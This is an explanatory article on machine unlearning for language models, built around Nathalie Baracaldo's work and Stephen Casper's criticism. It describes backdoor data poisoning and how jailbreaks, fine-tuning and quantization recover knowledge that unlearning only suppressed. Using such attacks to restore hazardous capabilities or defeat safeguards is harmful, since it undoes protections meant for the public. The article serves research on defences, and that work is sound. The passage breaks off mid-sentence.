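# Nathalie Baracaldo on whether machine unlearning can remove hazardous knowledge from language models

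## Who Nathalie Baracaldo is and what machine unlearning means

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer shows the influence of chosen data, knowledge or behaviour. Interest in it has grown with large language models, which learn from enormous collections of documents and pick up private details, copyrighted passages and dangerous technical knowledge. Retraining such a model without the unwanted material is slow and very expensive, so researchers look for ways to change the finished model. They disagree about whether current methods remove knowledge from a model or only stop the model from showing it. The difference matters most for hazardous knowledge, which could help someone cause serious harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity.

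Nathalie Baracaldo develops such methods at IBM and speaks about them in public. IBM Research lists her as manager of AI Security and Privacy Solutions, senior research scientist and Master Inventor (a title IBM gives for contributions to its intellectual property). She came to the subject from computer security. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Meet Nathalie Baracaldo, Ph.D. in IS*, she earned her doctorate there in 2016, after a master's and two undergraduate degrees at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. She then led the team that designed IBM's framework for federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without sharing their data. She was also primary investigator for a programme on making AI robust against deception, run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

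Baracaldo told Howell (2020), in the interview *Nathalie Baracaldo, IBM Research*, that audiences for her doctoral work on detecting insider attacks kept asking how it affected privacy. Those questions were one reason she turned to federated learning. Her other main interest was data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the data used to train someone else's model. Some attackers want to make the model worse in general, while others plant a back door, so that the model passes ordinary tests and fails only on inputs the attacker has prepared.

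Studying what bad training data does to a model leads naturally to unlearning, which is meant to undo those effects. Her publications follow that path. ML Anthology's *Baracaldo, Nathalie* lists papers on poisoning and federated learning from 2021 onwards, then *FairSISA* (2023), on the fairness of unlearning in language models, and *Split, Unlearn, Merge* (2024), which uses attributes of the data to make unlearning more effective. *WAGLE* (2024) examines how a model's individual weights affect unlearning, and a 2025 paper aims to make unlearning survive later training. Her entry in one bibliographic database, *Nathalie Baracaldo*, lists at least 82 papers between 2011 and 2025, so these are a small part of her output.

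### Her public statements

There is little to draw on outside Baracaldo's papers. The main source for her own words is IBM's *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content*, an undated article by the IBM writer Aili McConnon. In its three short quotations, Baracaldo presents unlearning as an addition to other defences and concedes that the methods are immature. McConnon wrote the explanations around them.

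In September 2024 Baracaldo was a guest on episode 21 of IBM's podcast *Mixture of Experts*. The episode page, IBM's *OpenAI o1 preview, Agentforce, AI in fantasy football, and machine unlearning*, names her and lists unlearning as one of four topics. On 9 October 2024 her colleague Kush Varshney drew attention to an IBM Research blog post on unlearning, published that month, in a notice that does not mention her, *Why we’re teaching LLMs to forget things* (Varshney, 2024). The privacy professionals' association IAPP scheduled a panel in Seattle for 9 October 2026, with Baracaldo as one of four speakers. The organisers' agenda entry, *Learning About Unlearning* (IAPP, 2026), describes unlearning as a promising aid to data deletion and copyright enforcement, but this is not evidence of her own view.

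Baracaldo's most detailed published treatment of the field is *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of definitions, methods and tests that she co-authored with thirteen other people. Her co-authors included Varshney and Stephen Casper, then at MIT, who has become a critic of unlearning as a safeguard. She put her name to the positions in the survey, though she did not necessarily write the sentences that state them.

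### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means deleting the unwanted examples from the training data and retraining the model from scratch. Liu and colleagues note that researchers often treat it as the gold standard, because a model cannot be influenced by data it was never trained on. But each deletion request requires the entire training set and a full training run. Someone also has to find the unwanted examples first, which may be impossible in a corpus of internet text.

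Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes the aim as a model equivalent to the retrained one, or at least one that "behaves like" it, which is a much weaker standard. Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, which leaves no retrained model to measure the approximation against. TOFU, a benchmark built on biographies of 200 invented authors, is one way around this problem. Researchers train a model on all the biographies, try to make it unlearn some of them, and compare the result with a model trained only on the rest. The comparison is affordable because the invented authors appear nowhere else in the training data.

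Even a perfect match might not prove that data had been erased. Liu and colleagues describe "data forging" attacks, in which someone swaps the batches of examples used in training for different ones that lead to nearly the same weights, and could then claim to have erased data without doing so. Baracaldo co-wrote a 2024 paper arguing that such forgery is harder than it looks. In the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto therefore called unlearning "an algorithmic property", meaning that it depends on the procedure that produced the model, and the finished weights may not be enough to establish it.

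### The usual objective

Most approximate methods work from two collections of text. The forget set stands for what the model should lose and the retain set for what it should keep. Liu and colleagues write the common formulation as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a prompt, and ℓ is the prediction loss, which is large when the model assigns a reply low probability. The first term runs over the forget set D_f, where y_f is the reply the developer wants after unlearning, such as "I don't know" or an answer with invented names instead of the real ones. Lowering this term makes that reply more likely. The second term runs over the retain set D_r and keeps the model's ordinary answers as they were.

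The number λ, zero or greater, sets how heavily the objective weighs preserving other knowledge against forgetting. If λ is too small, almost nothing penalises damage outside the forget set, and the model can satisfy the objective by answering "I don't know" to every question. If λ is too large, training leaves the model much as it was. No value of λ determines where the forget set's subject ends, and closely related knowledge tends to be damaged too.

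Other unlearning methods don't need a desired reply. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this quickly wrecks the model. Each step changes the weights about as much for an answer the model no longer gives as for one it still gives, so the weights keep drifting until the output is gibberish.

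Their remedy, negative preference optimisation or NPO, comes from a technique that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answers and puts the forget set in their place. It minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\log\big(1+r^{\beta}\big)\Big], \qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where r is the probability the model now gives to the unwanted answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier. With β = 1, once the answer has become nine times less likely, the multiplier is down to 0.2, and it goes on shrinking towards zero. The method in effect stops pushing on what the model has already stopped saying. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when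 unlearning half of the data, where earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, ignores replies altogether and works on activations, the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, start by drawing a random vector u and holding it fixed. They then train the model so that, at one chosen layer, its activations on every token of forget-set text move towards a scaled-up copy of u:

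$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{t}\,\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big]$$

The later layers receive oversized noise instead of a usable representation. A second term, whose weight works like λ above, penalises any change from the original activations on harmless text, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles. In practice they change the weights of only three layers.

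The method is imprecise. Their unlearned model retained college biology and college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the targeted ones. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes this kind of damage to disturbing activations without regard to the features they encode, when wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap. Neither the NPO loss nor the RMU loss has a term for how easily someone could recover the lost answer, which matters for every claim about hazardous knowledge.

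### Copyright, privacy and safety

Developers want unlearning for three different purposes. The first is to remove the influence of particular data, as when a publisher objects to the use of a book or a person invokes the European right to be forgotten. Liu and colleagues cite a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission called for the destruction of a weight-loss application built on illegally held health information from children. Unlearning might have offered a less extreme remedy. In such cases, retraining without the data is almost by definition the right answer, and the test of an approximate method is how closely its result matches that of retraining.

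Safety depends on what a model can do. A developer who wants a model to be useless for designing a pathogen does not care which paper the knowledge came from, and it probably came from many. Deleting one textbook and retraining would satisfy a request from its publisher, but the model would still have the capability if the same material appears in lecture notes and review articles. For safety, then, the gold standard of retraining without the data is only as good as the list of sources to delete. This also means that the forget set need not come from the training data. Li and colleagues assembled theirs from biology papers and documents on the code-sharing site GitHub, as samples of a subject, and hoped that the effect would spread to the rest of that subject.

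Removing the influence of particular data and removing a capability can overlap. When two Microsoft researchers tried to make a model forget Harry Potter, which looks like a copyright problem, they tried to suppress everything about the character, whether the model had learned it from the novels or from fans' online discussions. The distinction still matters, because evidence that unlearning satisfies a deletion request is little evidence that it removes a model's hazardous capabilities.

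### Removal and suppression

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn a harmless fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and the model stops answering "Paris". Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, point out that this could happen in several ways. The model may have lost the fact, the meaning of the word "capital", or the tendency to put a noun after "is". When they unlearned the French capital, the model also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly.

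Suppression means that the model no longer answers "Paris" in ordinary use, but someone can still recover the answer, perhaps with an oddly worded question or a little further training on the capitals of Asia. If "Paris" comes back after training that never mentioned France, the answer must have been in the weights all along. Researchers call such a return "relearning". Removal means that nobody can recover the answer from the weights without teaching the model again that the capital of France is Paris.

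The two claims need very different evidence. Recovering the knowledge once is enough to disprove removal, but a failed attempt doesn't prove removal because another attempt might succeed. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes current techniques as much closer to refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, than to removal.

### What a WMDP score measures

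The standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, written by specialists at a cost of more than $200,000. Li and colleagues left out truly sensitive material because publishing it would help attackers. The benchmark is called a proxy because its questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous kind, closely related to it, or a component of it.

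Each question has four options, labelled A to D. The model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability, and its score is the percentage of questions it gets right. Guessing would score about 25%, which is the usual target for unlearning. A score far below that would be suspicious, because a model needs some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them consistently. RMU reduced the score of a small open model, Zephyr-7B, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

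Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score does not mean a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The first reading is less reliable for an unlearned model. A score near 25% shows that the model no longer ranks the right letter first, but this could happen whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU may hide knowledge more than it unlearns it, since it alters only three layers.

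## Baracaldo's case for unlearning beside retraining, filtering and guardrails

Baracaldo's public argument for unlearning begins with what models retain from training: "Whatever data is learned—the good and the bad—it will stick," she says in the IBM article. Developers filter the training data, train the model to decline certain questions and inspect its output, but McConnon writes that unwanted material still gets through. Once a model has learned that material, the data filter has already failed, and the remaining defences have to work on every query.

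Unlearning gives the developer a way to respond at that point. Baracaldo says she loves that developers can keep data filtering and their other defences, and can also "'patch' or modify the model whenever we see something goes wrong". The word "patch" comes from computer security, her original field, where vendors repair flaws after release without expecting the repairs to replace a firewall.

At its strongest, this is a case for unlearning as one more layer of defence, which can be useful without being reliable. Suppose an output filter misses one in ten harmful answers, and unlearning prevents four in five of the harmful answers the model would otherwise produce. If the two fail independently, 2% of those answers get through instead of 10%. The gain is smaller if the same prompts tend to defeat both, but unlearning still helps as long as it stops some answers the filter misses.

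Baracaldo also says the patch is there "to remove everything that's unwanted", which is a stronger claim than the argument for an extra layer requires. Varshney says the aim is for the model to behave "as if it never saw the information". Suppressing the information without removing it would meet that standard in ordinary use.

Baracaldo acknowledges that "methods to unlearn are still in their infancy and they don't yet scale well." Researchers working with Olmo-7B, an open model from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), grouped facts by how often they occur in its training data and found that frequent ones were harder to erase. If the same holds for hazardous knowledge, the facts repeated most often, such as those found in many textbooks, will be the hardest to unlearn. The researchers also found that, as models grow, different tests can give conflicting results about the collateral damage.

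### Months against 224 seconds

McConnon contrasts retraining, which takes months and costs millions of dollars, with an unlearning run by Baracaldo's team that took 224 seconds. McConnon reports that the run cut a Llama model's toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8% without affecting its accuracy on other tasks, but doesn't give the model's size or the hardware used. The 224 seconds also exclude the time needed to assemble a forget set, find settings that work and check for damage. Even so, unlearning is vastly faster and cheaper than retraining.

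In *Technologist Roundtable*, Gray and Smith (2025) summarise a meeting of technical experts and data protection regulators that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, held on 17 July 2025. The group discussed cheaper ways to retrain. A developer could collect deletion requests and handle them all at the next scheduled retraining, or save copies of the model during training and restart from the last one made before the unwanted data went in. The participants doubted that collecting requests would work in practice. Removing a lot of data can make a model worse, and developers with a mature model may prefer updating it to training a new one.

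The comparison of times also leaves out how sure the developer can be of the result. After retraining, the developer knows that the model has never seen the deleted data, but after 224 seconds of unlearning, the developer has to rely on tests to judge whether it worked.

However, the guarantee covers only the data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a retrained model may still generate a deleted phone number because it has learned the format from other phone numbers. In a simpler example from the roundtable, a model learns from one sentence that Lucy will be at John's house on Saturday and from another that John's house is in Washington. It can then work out that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, even if no single document contains that information. Similarly, a model might piece together a dangerous procedure from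 papers that nobody thought to delete.

The toxicity result has a different limitation, because a model can become less likely to produce insults without losing any knowledge of them. The fall from 15.4% to 4.8% shows that the model's behaviour changed, which is what a developer worried about abusive output wants. It is not evidence that the same treatment would remove instructions for growing a virus.

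### Split, unlearn, merge

McConnon credits the IBM team with a framework called SPUNGE. Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), including Baracaldo, describe it in detail in *Split, Unlearn, Merge*. They observe that a forget set usually mixes different kinds of text. Toxic text about women differs from toxic text about Muslims, for example, but a normal unlearning run treats them as one thing. SPUNGE splits the forget set by an attribute, such as the group the text attacks. It then runs unlearning on each part separately, starting from the original model each time, and merges the resulting models into one.

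One of the unlearning methods they used inside this framework is task-vector negation, which starts by making the model worse. The developer fine-tunes it on the unwanted text and records how much each weight changes. This list of changes is the task vector. The developer then returns to the original model and moves every weight the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{original}}-\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\theta_{\text{original}})$$

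Here λ is the size of the step, and is unrelated to the λ that weights the retain set in the usual objective. Kadhe and colleagues set it to 1. If a weight starts at 0.50 and training on toxic text raises it to 0.58, the change is 0.08 and the new weight is 0.42. With λ at 0.5, the new weight would be 0.46. The method relies on the assumption that reversing the changes that made the model more toxic will make it less toxic, and does not involve locating where the model stores anything.

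Merging has to reconcile several such models. Suppose five of them changed the same weight by −0.08, −0.06, −0.04, +0.05 and −0.001. The merging method, TIES, first discards each model's smallest changes, here the −0.001. The remaining four add up to a negative number, so TIES averages only the negative ones and gets −0.06. Applied at full strength, this takes the weight from 0.50 to 0.44. A plain average of all five would have moved it less than half as far.

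Kadhe and colleagues measured toxicity by prompting the models with statements from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless text about 13 demographic groups, and using a classifier to identify toxic completions. They split the forget set by demographic group, using five of the 13. The original Llama2-7b gave toxic completions 15.95% of the time. Task-vector negation reduced this to 4.26%, and SPUNGE to 2.96%.

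Average accuracy on ten standard benchmarks fell only slightly, from 56.29% to 55.72%. But the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 15.01% to 9.47%, and a better score on a test of truthfulness helped offset that drop in the average.

No pair of numbers in the paper matches the 15.4% and 4.8% in McConnon's IBM article. The closest result comes from another experiment, in which Kadhe and colleagues split the forget set into explicit toxicity, such as slurs, and implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes. In that experiment, the rate fell from 15.95% to 4.81%, and the mathematics score fell to 4.16%. If McConnon was describing that experiment, unlearning did reduce the model's accuracy on at least one other task.

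Task-vector negation did not work for hazardous knowledge. In preliminary trials it could not unlearn the material and keep the model's general performance. Kadhe and colleagues therefore combined SPUNGE with RMU, splitting the forget set into biology and cybersecurity, and tested it on Zephyr-7B:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.55% | 43.63% | 58.15% |
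| RMU | 31.26% | 27.62% | 56.48% |
| SPUNGE with RMU | 27.57% | 26.47% | 55.83% |

They report an 11.8% gain over RMU in biology, which is relative and equals 3.69 percentage points. Guessing scores about 25%, so the gain closes more than half of the remaining gap between RMU's score and chance.

Kadhe and colleagues introduce unlearning by criticising ordinary safety training, which adversarial prompts break through and later fine-tuning can weaken even when the new data is harmless. They did not test whether adversarial prompts or further training could recover the knowledge from their unlearned models, so it is unknown whether SPUNGE does better. The results are also early and come from models of seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Baracaldo's 2025 paper on a method called ILU addresses the problem of later training.

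Her other 2024 method, *WAGLE*, limits how much of the model changes. She and her co-authors score each weight by its effect on the forget set, adjust the score for the effect on the retain set, and update only the top-ranked weights. When they used it with NPO on Zephyr-7B, the general-knowledge score was 50.3%, compared with 37.5% when NPO changed every weight. The WMDP biology score, where lower is better, was also slightly better, at 30.2% compared with 33.2%.

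### The dispute over guardrails

For a developer who only wants to change a model's behaviour, a guardrail takes fewer resources than any of these methods. Liu, Baracaldo, Casper and colleagues accept in their survey that prompts and filters are promising where developers cannot access a model's weights. But they argue that such measures may not produce genuinely unlearned models and can give "a false sense of security". They compare these measures to certain defences for image classifiers that looked strong because they hid the signal attackers normally followed, but were still vulnerable.

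A filter clearly leaves the model itself unchanged, but it is less clear whether unlearning is any safer. Liu and colleagues cite two papers to show that guardrails are open to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). Elsewhere in the survey, they cite the same two papers as evidence that people can extract information from models after unlearning.

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tested guardrails on three unlearning benchmarks. They assumed a user who reaches the model only through the developer's interface and asks honest questions. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, one of their filters searched for the authors' names. It blocked every question about the authors in the smallest forget set and 92% in the largest, and let through every permitted question. The filter removed no information from the model,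 so TOFU's simple accuracy scores can't show whether a model has lost the information or has a filter in front of it.

On WMDP, they used a small model to judge whether each question would suit a general college exam. If the answer was no, they told the main model to give a random wrong answer. This is how the filter compared with RMU:

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Virology | Computer security | General knowledge |
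|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 52.4% | 65.0% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 45.0% | 57.1% |
| Input filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 48.2% | 64.0% | 56.6% |

The filter was clearly worse than RMU at blocking hazardous questions, especially in biology. It was far better at leaving neighbouring subjects intact, where RMU did most of its damage. Thaker and colleagues also report a lower score for the filter than for RMU in chemistry, but this is hardly a fair comparison, since Li and colleagues had not tried to unlearn chemistry.

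Guardrails can also make a model less useful. For a benchmark on Harry Potter, Thaker and colleagues told Llama-2-7B to answer as if it had never heard of the books. Its familiarity with them fell by half, but its score on an unrelated test of common sense also fell, from 57.7% to 18.9%. Filters can also fail as the list of forbidden topics grows. When Llama-2-7B was used as a filter without further training and had 20 authors to block, it let through correct answers to only 21% of the permitted questions. Thaker and colleagues concede that unlearning may have the advantage when there are many requests.

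According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Highlights from FPF's July 2025 Technologist Roundtable*, the experts agreed that exact and approximate unlearning were still research topics and that most developers relied on guardrails, using filters to suppress unwanted output. The experts were A. Feder Cooper, Ken Ziyu Liu, Weijia Shi and Pratyush Maini. Cooper and Liu had also written the critique of unlearning with Bogen, so the two sources are not independent. At least one participant took a position close to that of Baracaldo's survey, arguing that filters can be jailbroken and that what a model stores matters regardless of what it normally outputs.

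### When the weights are public

Thaker and colleagues' comparison applies to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the filter. Unlearning changes the weights, so every downloaded copy includes those changes. This is the best reason to prefer unlearning to a guardrail. McConnon similarly notes that flaws in an open model spread to every application built on it.

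But developers have to patch a downloadable model before releasing it, unlike a hosted one, because they cannot recall the copies people already have. Thaker and colleagues conclude that, for private data, unlearning makes little sense once the original weights are out. They are less pessimistic about harmful content, since companies building on a model have reasons to install the improved version. However, someone who wants the harmful content has every reason to keep the old version.

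The test for an output in American copyright law is whether it is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and Bogen and colleagues explain that no program can reliably decide that. A filter can catch long passages copied word for word. To block pictures of Spider-Man, it has to recognise him, so the system as a whole still contains information about him. If a publisher objects that the developer trained on a book at all, changing the outputs doesn't address the objection, and retraining is the only one of these remedies that clearly does.

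The Microsoft researchers who tried to make a model forget Harry Potter published the resulting model, so outsiders could test it. A blogger downloaded it and asked whether it knew what a muggle was. According to *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, on Shostack + Friends Blog, the model correctly explained the word but attributed the books to Terry Pratchett. Explaining a word is unlikely to infringe copyright. But the researchers had claimed to have "effectively" erased the model's ability to recall such content, and a plain question brought some of it back.

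Filtering is an awkward way to handle deletion requests made for privacy. Thaker and colleagues' filters for TOFU relied on the names of the authors to be removed, so a real service using the same method would have to keep a list of the people who had asked for erasure. Retraining removes the person's data, but Bogen and colleagues describe how a retrained model could still predict someone's health from training data about similar people and a few details in the prompt. It is unsettled whether the European right to erasure applies to trained models.

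The honest user in Thaker and colleagues' tests is a poor guide to hazardous knowledge, where the concern is a user trying to get past the safeguards. Baracaldo's argument for combining defences works well for a hosted model, because a filter can let ordinary virology questions through and unlearning can limit what an attacker gets after evading the filter. However, Gray and Smith report that unlearning information about bioweapons may make a model worse at science and even at writing essays. If the model's weights are public, the filter no longer helps. That leaves unlearning and data filtering, which Casper favours, and the value of unlearning then depends on how much work it takes to restore the knowledge.

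## Stephen Casper's criticism and what he and Baracaldo agree on

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, wants much the same thing from unlearning as Baracaldo does. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, he argued that language models should know only what they need to. He cited evidence that models keep harmful capabilities after safety training, and that a little further training, sometimes on as few as ten examples, can bring them back. He criticizes current unlearning methods for having the same weakness, and says the usual tests don't reveal it.

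### From a test score to a safety claim

A question-and-answer test measures what a model shows when asked in the expected way. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), including Casper as joint last author, showed how much can depend on the choice of test. They examined the model that two Microsoft researchers had tried to make forget Harry Potter. Those researchers had asked it to complete passages and used GPT-4 to judge how much familiarity with the books the completions showed. On this measure, the unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

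Lynch and colleagues suspected that the measure favoured the method, because a model needs to use terms from the books to score well and the Microsoft researchers had trained theirs to avoid those terms. When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions instead, most of the difference disappeared, and the unlearned model did better than the original on questions that required short written answers. But it remained less familiar with the books when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, so the unlearning had some general effect. Of the 17 earlier works they surveyed, only one had tested whether further training brought the knowledge back, and none had tried jailbreak prompts.

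A safety claim has to cover what someone can recover from a model, especially once its weights are public and anyone can retrain it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that attackers have consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps, each a single update of the weights.

Some methods are designed to resist this. Their developers often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues say the best ones last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. These figures use different units, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples.

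A good test score does not establish that knowledge has been removed if the test measures only the model's outputs and safety depends on what someone can recover. This argument is strongest for open models. When a model stays on the developer's servers, an attacker may have only prompts to work with, so suppression that withstands hostile prompts is more useful. But some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have broken safeguards that way too.

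Casper and his colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only make the attack harder. They suggest ways to improve unlearning, such as training for longer or against a wider range of attacks, but raise the possibility of "fundamental limitations" in what any method applied after training can remove. Baracaldo's description of the methods as "still in their infancy" suggests that they will mature, whereas Casper leaves open whether they can.

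### The dual-use problem

Even if unlearning removed every targeted fact, a model might work out the dangerous ones from what remained. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned how to exploit security flaws but can reconstruct an exploit from basic programming concepts. A developer can't remove those concepts without making the model useless for programming. Casper is a co-author who contributed technical feedback and copy-editing, while Fazl Barez led the project and wrote most of the paper.

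Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. A forget set can list facts, but the capability may depend on material that no one would think to include. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because a deletion request concerns identifiable data.

The same knowledge can also be harmful or useful depending on who asks. A security professional needs the same details of a vulnerability that would help an attacker. Removing those details may even make the model less safe, because it could then fail to recognise the flaw in code it writes. Barez and colleagues argue mainly from examples and earlier research, so they show that harmful capabilities could be rebuilt this way, but not how often it happens or how much skill it takes.

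Data filtering and retraining also face the dual-use problem, so it is no reason to prefer them to unlearning. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question for filtering. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) treats it as an unsolved problem for the whole field and recommends combining controls on the training data, the weights and the deployed system.

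### Filtering the training data

Casper's main experimental work on an alternative is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper on which he is joint first author. Kyle O'Brien led the data filtering, and Casper led the work on rival safeguards and the attacks. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

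The filter first searched every document for terms drawn from the biology papers in the WMDP forget set. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two such terms and went straight into the training data. In the stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and restored those it rated harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

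They also found a flaw in the WMDP biology test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance, so a model could do fairly well without knowing any biology. To reduce this problem, they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, where models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

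O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that resembles RMU. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its activations on harmful text point in a different direction than they did before, which scrambles the information they carry. Before any attack, the two methods did about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions.

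The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related papers, about 300 million tokens in all, which was more than ten times as much as the safeguards applied after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. That quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on biological threats. The articles had nothing to do with biological threats, so circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge.

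In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not a great obstacle, since the attacks took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues hope that attackers will struggle more to find good training material, because assembling WMDP took specialists and a large budget. But in their 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for data would hold attackers back.

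Filtering also left several dangers in place:

- **Information in the prompt.** The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract containing the answer. A model with a search tool could find such material itself. Circuit breaking did prevent this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.
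- **Toxic behaviour.** Earlier experiments had found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness.
- **Poorly chosen filters.** Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering proved ineffective for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and suggest that the details of the filter matter.

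The first weakness could be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use information. A virologist with access would then get full answers even though the model's weights don't contain that knowledge.

The experiment also has limits. The models were small, were not trained to follow instructions and were less capable than other open models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of only one subject, using only multiple-choice questions. They did not test Baracaldo's methods, so although filtering outlasted circuit breaking, it may not outlast every form of unlearning.

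Filtering does nothing for an existing model unless the developer pays to train it again, and Baracaldo's "patch" is meant for existing models. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore a strong reason to filter before training, but it doesn't provide an alternative to unlearning for a developer with a finished model.

Casper's experiment also supports Baracaldo's advice to combine defences, because it showed that a method that fails by itself can still help. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted some attacks, including prompts that contained worked examples, better than models with either alone.

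### The survey they both signed

Casper and Baracaldo agree most clearly in the survey *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, which appeared in 2024 and then in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In it, Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearning "will be a valuable tool for making LLMs more trustworthy", but that the field has to change its approach. Their definition sets a high standard, requiring unlearning to eliminate the influence of its target and remove the associated capabilities, rather than just stop the model from showing them.

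They acknowledge that existing methods often fall short. People have recovered supposedly unlearned information with jailbreaks and further training. In one case, quantizing a model, a routine way to save memory by storing the weights less precisely, caused it to reproduce copyrighted text again without any further training.

Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to test unlearning as an attacker would. Researchers should use paraphrased questions, questions in other languages and questions that require several steps of reasoning, and they should test the model again after fine-tuning. They should also check whether the model has lost knowledge closely related to what it was meant to unlearn. If a developer wants a model to unlearn economics but keep econometrics, for example, researchers will learn little from a general-knowledge score about whether that worked.

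They also ask for "deep" changes to the model. One proposal is adversarial unlearning, in which the developer trains the model to resist an attacker who tries to recover the information during training. This takes a lot of computation, but they suggest reducing it by changing only the parts of the model that matter most for the target. Baracaldo's WAGLE uses a similar idea, selecting individual weights to update. They would also like mathematical guarantees of unlearning, but existing guarantees generally apply only to much smaller models of other kinds.

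Both researchers have endorsed unlearning as a goal, accepted that current methods are vulnerable and called for tougher tests. The contrast between them comes from comparing their separate work, not from a debate between them. Baracaldo's public comments concern what a developer can do when a finished model turns out to have a problem, while Casper is more concerned with what a developer can safely claim before releasing the weights. These positions are compatible as long as the developer treats unlearning as one layer of defence and doesn't claim that it has removed the knowledge.

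### Is "unlearning" the right word?

Two papers from 2026 argue that researchers use "unlearning" for different problems, but they disagree about which problem should keep the name. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish training from learning, because a model trains on particular examples but learns something more general from them. They would call removing particular examples "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent.

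They define each by the model it should resemble. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, S_full every example of the concept in the training data, and A the training procedure. The two targets are then

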